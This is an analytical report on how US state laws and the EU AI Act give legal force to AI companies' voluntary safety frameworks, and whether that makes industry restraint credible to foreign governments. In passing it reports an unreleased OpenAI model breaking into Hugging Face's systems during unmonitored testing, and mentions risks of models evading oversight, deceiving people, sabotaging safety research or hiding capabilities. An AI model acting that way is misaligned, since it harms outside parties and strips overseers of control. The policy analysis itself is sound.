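# Turning voluntary AI safety frameworks into law, and whether it makes industry restraint credible abroad

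## Company safety frameworks and why foreign governments doubt them

A safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI company will test its frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and what it will do if one proves dangerous. It covers a short list of severe dangers, such as help with building biological weapons. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven more companies had published their own by early 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

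Companies wrote their safety frameworks voluntarily and could drop them at will. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have since passed laws that attach legal duties to these frameworks, and China is addressing some of the same issues through national standards. Giving legal force to companies' voluntary commitments is called codification.

The usual argument for turning safety frameworks into law is that it protects the public at home from careless developers. But companies in the United States and China do most frontier development, and each government bases its policy partly on what it expects the other country's companies to do. A government can more easily ask its own developers to hold back dangerous models if it expects foreign developers to do the same. If it expects them to race, it has a reason, or at least an excuse, not to ask. It therefore matters whether a California or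 EU law lets the Chinese government rely on a company's restraint, and whether a Chinese standard does the same for the US government.

### What a framework contains

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in version 3.1 since April, is typical of company frameworks. Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets thresholds, called "critical capability levels", at the minimum capabilities a model would need for that harm to occur. These levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and AI that speeds up AI research. A lower set of "tracked" levels covers significant but less severe risks.

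Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google tests the model's abilities against each critical level, giving it extra tools and computing power to show what a determined user could get out of it. Google also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model crosses one, Google draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on securing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and on protections in use, such as training the model to refuse some requests and monitoring what people do with it. At a critical level, Google also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

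The last part, the promise about what happens next, is much looser. Google will treat a model that has crossed a threshold as fit for release if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. In that judgment, it may consider whether rival models on the market are just as capable and poorly protected, since its own release would then add little risk. Security may fall short of the recommended level if it matches what others apply to similar models. For misuse dangers, the test of protections in use applies only to outside release, so Google can keep developing the model and using it internally without passing the test. If an alert goes off but Google thinks the model is still far from the critical level, Google may respond in part by moving the alert threshold.

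Each of these clauses can be defended, because the science of measuring AI risk is young, and Google admits that its assessments will be partly subjective. Still, an outsider could read the whole document and be unable to predict whether Google would release a given model.

Some companies have gone further and promised to halt development at a specified threshold. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts with nominees from more than 30 countries, compares the published frameworks. According to the report, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. At "High" the company must have safeguards and security controls in place, and at "Critical" it must halt further development until they meet a specified standard. Meta's framework had a similar top threshold, at which development stops. All of the frameworks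 are based on if-then rules, which are attractive because a company can accept them while the "if" still looks remote.

### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

Most of these frameworks exist because of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to publish a framework, to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Governments hosted the summit and announced the commitments but gave themselves no power to enforce them.

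That December, the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body within a government research academy, released safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says the text closely mirrors the Seoul commitments. The signatories renewed their pledges at a Shanghai conference in the summer of 2025, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks, but DeepSeek was missing from the second round. The same article calls worldwide compliance with the Seoul commitments patchy and finds that, at that point, none of the Chinese companies that had signed them had fulfilled them. China's closest equivalent to a Western-style framework came from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, which published it in 2025 together with test results.

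The Chinese companies' commitments have also served as diplomacy. When the *International AI Safety Report* reached Washington in February 2026, *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, told foreign readers about the 17 companies' pledges and China's official governance framework. It is reasonable to advertise the pledges, but they need to be more than words if anyone abroad is to act on them.

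### Why another government may discount the promises

Much of the difficulty is that the frameworks are vaguely worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies qualify the most important actions, including a pause in development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate.

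The benchmark is hard for such a young field, and it scores what companies wrote down, while what they do may be better or worse. Several of the documents have changed since they were scored. But a company that matched the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the vagueness of the companies' frameworks is at least partly a choice.

Companies can also change their frameworks. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Google's has had four in two years, according to Google DeepMind's version history. Many revisions are harmless and a few add oversight, but one was major. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The February 2026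 rewrite separated Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and the July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps the split. The company writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace.

What remains of Anthropic's old promise depends on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case, it promises to match them, delaying if necessary. It makes no comparable promise to wait in the messier, more likely situation between these two.

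Observers disagree about this change. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points hold for a foreign government. The new text is more believable because it requires less of the company, and the old text turned out to be less reliable than it looked. The conditional clauses also amount to an offer to Beijing that if Chinese developers can show strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them. But each side needs good evidence about the other before the offer takes effect, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which scenario it is in.

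OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 shows what outsiders see when a company reaches a threshold in its own safety framework. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow work on the model until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* described this as a pause in some internal work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that on 18 August OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating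 on 1 September. The company released the model on 3 September with strengthened protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

A sympathetic reader will conclude that the framework worked, because the company responded to a warning by slowing work and improving safeguards before it released the model. I think this reading may well be right.

But a partial pause is less than a halt to further development, and OpenAI itself decided that the new safeguards were good enough in the same weeks that it was replacing the rules. At the end of September, it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

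Events in the same weeks showed that a safety framework can fail even when a company acts in good faith. During testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, by its chief scientist's account, the company had underestimated what the model could do. An if-then rule works only if the company notices that its condition has been met.

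Finally, outsiders have little evidence to check any of this against. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks, little public information and no standardised audits. Companies sometimes report on themselves. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from its policy's first year, including a round of tests finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, and its revised policy doubled the interval between tests to six months. The candour is welcome, but the public learned of these lapses because Anthropic chose to publish them. Even the White House depended on goodwill in the Astra case. An official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of the delay voluntarily.

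### What would make a promise credible

A credible commitment is a promise others can rely on because breaking it would be damaging or difficult for whoever made it. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways state leaders can convince rivals that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands, by arranging to suffer a loss later if they go back on their word, or sink costs, by taking a loss now, as when a state mobilises troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but doing so carries a greater risk of war.

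The two work differently, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose a company would gain *b* by breaking its promise and releasing a poorly protected model early. Suppose a breach brings a penalty *c* with probability *p*. A company that looks only at money keeps its word when

*p* × *c* > *b*.

Tying hands increases what a company loses if it breaks its commitment. A guaranteed fine of $1 million won't deter a company that expects to earn $100 million from the breach, unless lost customers, departing staff or a court order make up the difference. Sinking a cost doesn't change the incentive to break the commitment, because the money is gone whether or not the company keeps it. But the spending gives others some evidence that the company cares about safety, since one that didn't care would probably not have paid.

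Anthropic's six-week delay of its newest model, announced on 30 November 2026, is a recent example of a sunk cost. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company was using the time to develop new protections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with progress by January. Six weeks without a flagship product is a real commercial sacrifice, as is the roughly 20% of extra computing that OpenAI's new monitoring uses. A rival government can learn something from both, but not how either company will treat the model after next, when commercial pressure may be worse.

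Law is the standard tool for limiting one's own future choices, but laws vary a great deal in how much they limit them. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott et al., 2000) proposes three measures for international agreements that also work well for company promises. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the party. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. An arrangement can be high on one measure and low on another.

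A purely voluntary framework imposes almost no obligation, and the scores from Stelling and colleagues suggest modest precision. Anthropic's policy does delegate some oversight to outsiders. It provides for outside reviewers, whom a trust separate from management must approve, and for a third party to check about once a year that the company followed its own procedures. But the full outside review is compulsory only if the trust requests it, or if a report both covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits important information. The reviewers comment, but the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the decisions, with approval from the board and the trust in some cases.

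### Five conditions for credibility abroad

Put together, these ideas give five conditions that a law has to meet before another state can treat company restraint as dependable.

1. The law binds the company to something that matters. A duty to publish a document restrains little if the company fills in the contents. It also matters which document the law reaches. OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices beyond what the law requires, remains the foundation of its approach. Anthropic likewise handles statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.
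2. The company cannot easily rewrite what binds it. Otherwise it can lower the standard shortly before it would have failed to meet it, and never commit a breach.
3. Someone finds breaches and punishes them, at a price that bears some relation to what the breach would earn. In the inequality above, this is *p* and *c*.
4. The law lasts. A legislature can repeal it and a national government may override a state's version, so a company or a foreign government that expects this will discount the law from the start.
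5. A foreign government can observe all of this, including the enforcement.

Strength in one part of a law does not make up for failure in another. A ruinous fine is useless if the company can remove the duty by rewriting it, and a permanent statute is equally useless if nobody checks for breaches. A law could restrain companies thoroughly even if foreign governments had no way to observe it. It would then improve safety without influencing policy abroad.

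Writing a safety framework into law can have two effects that are easily confused. It can change how a company behaves, and it can signal what the company or the state intends. A law that requires what companies already do constrains them little on the day it passes, beyond making it harder to backslide, but it may still show that legislators were willing to take on a powerful industry. A company can also send a signal before any rule exists by asking for binding rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay by Anthropic's chief executive that announced the company's delay, set out principles for legislation next to a list of steps the company had already taken voluntarily. A company that fought a law and lost has signalled nothing encouraging, though the law may still constrain it effectively.

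It also matters whose intentions a law reveals. Fearon was writing about national leaders, who speak for the government that will later act. A company speaks only for itself, and a US state legislature does not speak for the federal government. A California statute is therefore good evidence of what the state's legislators intend, but much weaker evidence of what a president would ask of the same company in a crisis.

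## How California, New York and Illinois bind companies to their own frameworks

California became the first US state to give safety frameworks legal force when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy most of it. All three states require large AI companies to write and publish their own rules and penalise companies that break them, but none limits how dangerous a model may be.

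### Which companies and risks SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company can't get under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large technology company meets the revenue threshold.

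The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the revenue threshold left out small companies with powerful models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Their letter appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Business groups have their own reasons for wanting a bill to look badly aimed, but the point is fair, and it affects how the law looks from abroad. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to provide little more than a basic report on each model and notice of serious incidents, however capable its models are. Larger foreign developers may face the full set of duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that SB 53 is not expressly limited to companies based in California, so it may apply outside the state.

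A framework has to deal only with catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
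- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Large-scale manipulation, which Google's framework covers, is not on the list. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government.

### What a framework must describe

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out the ten topics. The company has to describe how it approaches:

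1. using national and international standards and industry best practices
2. setting thresholds for when a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them
3. applying safeguards in response to the test results
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
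7. protecting the weights of unreleased models
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. running its internal governance so that all of this happens
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including models that get around oversight.

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" thresholds, but it doesn't set where a threshold should lie or which safeguard should follow when a model crosses it. The Assembly committee told legislators that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. On that reading, a company that never uses outside assessors could satisfy the fifth item by stating this.

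In the Act's findings, legislators note that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. They say they aim to increase transparency, and that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

There is a reasonable case for this design. A capability threshold that legislators wrote in 2025 could easily have been useless by 2026, and companies know far more about their own models than a state legislature does. A company can revise its framework as the science improves, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. But the strength of the law then depends on what each company chooses to write in its framework.

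SB 53 adds a duty to follow the framework. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework." The state can therefore enforce commitments that companies could previously abandon with little legal risk.

### Reports on each model and misleading statements

A framework describes a company's general practice. A developer must also publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, before or when it deploys the model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party involvement, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework.

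Companies can put all this in a system card, the technical document many already publish with a new model. In the card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI disclosed that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" capability in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. An outsider can compare such a disclosure with the company's framework and ask whether the promised safeguards were in place.

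The report is less useful for models that stay inside the company, because SB 53 requires it only for models the company deploys. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, other than mainly for development or evaluation. A company that uses a powerful model only for its own research doesn't have to publish a report on it. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. Companies also have some say over when a modified model needs a new report, because their frameworks describe how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

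SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are following their frameworks. It isn't limited to official filings, so it could presumably cover a blog post or an executive's interview. But it has little force against smaller developers, because the Act's penalty section applies only to large ones.

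The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincere belief does not excuse an unreasonable one. The exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework and breaks it has still failed to comply, though the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

### What California gave up along the way

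SB 53 is a much weaker successor to SB 1047, a bill that the same sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, carried in 2024. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols and the ability to shut it down. The bill also included independent audits and a new state board to oversee the industry. A first offence could have cost a company up to 10% of what it spent on computing to train the model, and a repeat offence up to 30%. Since the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first offence would have been around $10 million or more.

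Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it applied strict standards to large models regardless of how people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned a working group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, but argued that it also required independent assessment, because developers alone could not fully understand the risks of their technology.

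For a while SB 53 had both. The same committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), describes a draft that required companies to set out their protocols "in specific detail" and to publish their reasons if they went ahead with a release that would pose a catastrophic risk. From 2030, an independent auditor would have checked each year whether the company was following its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the company's safety practices. The clarity check was aimed at vague frameworks, and an auditor would have found it hard to approve one in which every important action happened "as appropriate".

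By September the drafters had removed the audits and the requirement for specific detail. To meet opponents' concerns, they had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and added the good-faith exception.

The July version of the bill required companies to write, implement and publish their protocols. The final version, from September, also required companies to "comply with" them. "Implement" may have meant much the same thing, but the final text leaves a company less room to argue that it had set up the right procedures and simply departed from them once.

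Anthropic was the only leading AI developer on the committee's list of supporters. In its letter, it argued that the bill would formalise what it and several rivals already did, and that without such a law competition might push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Signalling good intentions in this way demanded fairly little of Anthropic, because it expected to change little. But it was also accepting legal penalties for failing to do what it had previously done voluntarily.

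OpenAI lobbied against the bill, according to Fortune (2026). The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, both industry associations, opposed it outright. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation.

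OpenAI changed its position in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company now supported SB 53 and wanted it to also require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls. SB 53 mostly avoids prescribing what developers must do in this way. One expert told Fortune that the request might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. A foreign government doesn't have to settle OpenAI's motive, because the rule would bind the company either way if California adopted it.

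### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York also began with a stricter bill and ended up with almost the same law as California. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version prohibited companies from deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

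Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act or replace all of it with California's text. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Hochul and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed to replace much of the bill but keep several original provisions. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributes the changes to a clash between industry pressure and sponsors who wanted stronger rules. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

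The ban on unreasonably risky releases did not survive. Twice in two years, a state legislature passed a bill setting its own standard for when a company must not release a model, and both times the governor blocked that standard.

The Illinois bill, SB 315, faced no such fight over a release standard in its final stages. The Senate voted for it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

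All three laws use the same thresholds for computing and revenue and the same definition of catastrophic risk. They also share the ten framework topics, the duty to comply, the transparency report and the ban on misleading statements. The main differences in companies' duties are these:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the framework duty | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
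| Required description | How the company "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the company "handles" each topic | How the company "approaches" each topic |
| Statement to file before developing or operating a frontier model in the state | None | Yes, renewed at least every two years | Yes, renewed at least every year, from 1 January 2027 |
| Independent audit of compliance | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |

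New York's wording is a modest improvement. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a company to describe in detail how it handles thresholds, and a company that wrote only that it takes a careful approach would struggle to meet that requirement. The Act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could eventually specify how much detail is enough. California has no office that can write such rules for frameworks. Its Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the main definitions in California's Act, which the legislature would have to adopt.

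A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a statement identifying the company's owners, offices and contacts. This requirement is a little like a licence, but the company has no safety test to pass. New York's law is narrower than California's because it applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at New York's universities.

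The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* returns to California's looser wording, "approaches". It requires companies to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, which should make it easier to check claims across many models. Its larger addition is an annual audit of whether a company has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor is not required to judge whether the framework demands enough, or to carry out the clarity check from California's July draft.

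Companies may treat the three laws as one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, because developers release advanced models across the country. A company that wants to publish a single framework will have to make it detailed enough to satisfy New York's law.

### One release under two frameworks

Imagine a company, Alder, with $2 billion in annual revenue. In its framework, Alder promises not to deploy any model that can give a novice expert-level help in making a biological weapon unless a filter blocks such requests. Its newest model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and, in Alder's own tests, can give that level of help. The filter isn't ready, a rival is about to launch, and Alder sells access to the model without the filter.

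Under SB 53, the case against Alder goes like this:

1. Alder is above both the computing and the revenue thresholds, so it is a large frontier developer and has to comply with its framework.
2. Selling access to customers counts as deployment. Had Alder kept the model for its own engineers, it would not have deployed it in the Act's sense, and the promise would probably not have applied.
3. The attorney general has to show what Alder promised, that the model was above the stated level, and that the filter was missing. SB 53 does not require proof that the release hurt anyone, or that Alder meant to break its word.
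4. Alder must publish a transparency report that summarises its test results and the steps it took to fulfil its framework. An honest report would reveal most of the breach. If Alder claimed that the filter was running, it would commit a separate violation, and the good-faith exception wouldn't help, because Alder knew the truth.

This is a strong case, but its weak point is that much of the evidence would come from Alder itself. If Alder's testers had made less effort to draw out the model's abilities, they might have placed it below the threshold, and the promise would never have applied. The state would then have to show that the tests fell short of what Alder promised in its framework, which is hard if the framework contains little about how to test.

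A second imaginary company, Birch, has an identical model and test results. Its framework promises only that Birch will "consider" appropriate safeguards before deploying a model at this level. Birch's managers meet, discuss a filter, decide it would delay the launch, and release the model without one.

Birch has complied with its framework. California could act if nobody had considered safeguards, or if Birch had misled the public, for instance by announcing that it had strong protections. New York might argue that one sentence about considering safeguards is not a detailed description of how Birch handles them. But a successful claim would be about an inadequate document, so Birch could answer it by writing a longer one, and the release would remain lawful.

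So two companies do the same dangerous thing, and the law penalises the one that made the firmer promise. This gives every company's lawyers a reason to prefer Birch's wording. Stelling and colleagues found that such wording was already common before any of these laws took effect.

Companies also face some pressure to promise more. California's working group argued that when companies disclose their safety measures and outsiders verify them, deviations become visible and firms compete to do better. Publication at least lets customers, employees and foreign officials see that Birch has promised very little. But the working group's argument also relied on verification, and California dropped the audits.

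Real disputes are likely to fall somewhere between Alder and Birch. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behavior such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding true capabilities. The group said OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk but did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

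OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report released with the model. According to Fortune, OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

OpenAI may be right about what it originally meant, but it is uncomfortable for a company to publish its interpretation of a legal duty alongside the release that tests it. SB 53 requires courts to read the Act liberally to achieve its purposes, which might help the state argue against a convenient interpretation, but it has no rule for resolving an ambiguity in a company's framework. If a court decided that OpenAI's reading was wrong but reasonable, OpenAI would have failed to comply with its framework, yet the good-faith exception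 could still protect its statements that it had complied.

SB 53 may not cover a promise that OpenAI makes in its Preparedness Framework but not in its separate Frontier Governance Framework.

### How much obligation and precision the laws add

In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the three laws add much obligation but little precision. They add the most obligation to promises about procedure, such as Google's promise to test each new frontier model before its first outside release. If the framework Google publishes under SB 53 includes that promise, skipping the tests is a violation that a court can recognise without deciding how dangerous the model was.

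Legal force adds less to promises about outcomes, because companies have usually kept the final judgement for themselves. Google, for example, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The law can require Google to make that judgement, and perhaps to follow the process it described, but the state has no standard of its own for finding the judgement wrong.

The laws make frameworks more precise mostly by listing the topics they must cover. A company can no longer publish a framework that leaves out internal use or the security of its weights, and foreign readers can compare companies topic by topic. New York's demand for detail may add more precision, depending on how its new office uses its powers. None of this requires a company to say at what point it would refuse to release a model. An official in Beijing who wants to know what US state law forbids OpenAI or Google to do will have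 to look in the companies' own documents, especially at the verbs that state their commitments.

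## How the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice give frameworks legal weight

The EU's AI Act requires a company to assess and reduce the severe risks of its most capable models, whatever its own framework says. The framework is part of the evidence that the company has done so. Under the US state laws, by contrast, the framework itself is the standard, and a company breaks the law if it departs from it.

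The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce them a year later, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, did not postpone enforcement. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

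The EU AI Act imposes binding duties in a few broad sentences. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details one way to meet them.

### The binding duties

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) estimated that about 33 models were above that line. The Code's drafters expected to cover only 5 to 15 companies at any time, but one company can have several such models, which may explain some of the difference.

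The AI Act's threshold and duties do not depend on revenue. A small laboratory with a very powerful model would be exempt from most of California's SB 53 but not from the AI Act, though the Code lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways. Open-source models at this level are not exempt either.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The company can argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. So a company can't decide for itself whether the law covers its model.

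The duties are in Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The company has to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from developing, releasing or using the model
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
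- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 does not mention a safety framework or set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The Code fills the first gap.

### What signing the Code changes

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, with comments from more than 1,400 participants, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which consists of member state representatives, endorsed it three weeks later. The Commission says the Code "does not impose obligations" and only helps companies meet their existing obligations.

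That is right as a matter of law, but signing still makes a practical difference. For companies that sign, the European Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, so they know in advance what officials will look for. Officials will also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when they set a fine, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *EU AI Act* (2025). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also promised signatories leniency for the first year. Until August 2026, it would treat them as acting in good faith if they had not yet put every measure in place.

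Signing the Code does not change a company's duties under Article 55. The Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could in principle find that a company followed every measure and still failed to mitigate a risk.

Signing the Code is a weak commitment by itself, because a company can opt out of individual chapters and can withdraw at any time. If the AI Office updates the Code, each signatory decides whether to sign the new version. But a company that withdraws is still subject to the Act, and must then satisfy the Commission in the same way as a company that never signed.

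A company that declines to sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with the Code in a gap analysis. The Commission warns such companies to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials will know less about how they work. Latham & Watkins point out that the burden of proof is on the company, and that the AI Office may in practice expect standards comparable to the Code's. They add that holding these companies to the Code itself would undermine its voluntary nature.

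The Code may not remain in its present voluntary form. Under Article 56, the Commission can give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by a formal legal act (Future of Life Institute, *Article 56*). It is unclear what this would mean for companies that haven't signed. European standards bodies could also produce a technical standard to replace the Code. Companies that followed the standard would be legally presumed to comply with the AI Act, a presumption the Code doesn't give them.

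### From framework to model report

The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to developers of any general-purpose model, while its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this third chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter sets out ten commitments (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025), which a company works through in roughly the following order.

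Under the Code, a company must first write a framework that describes when it will run quick tests during development, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, what safeguards it would need at each level of risk, and who is responsible. Much of this resembles the frameworks that companies already publish, but two items are unusual. The company must estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. It must also disclose whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to go ahead with a model. None of the three US state laws requires either.

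Next, the company identifies the risks. Every signatory has to consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

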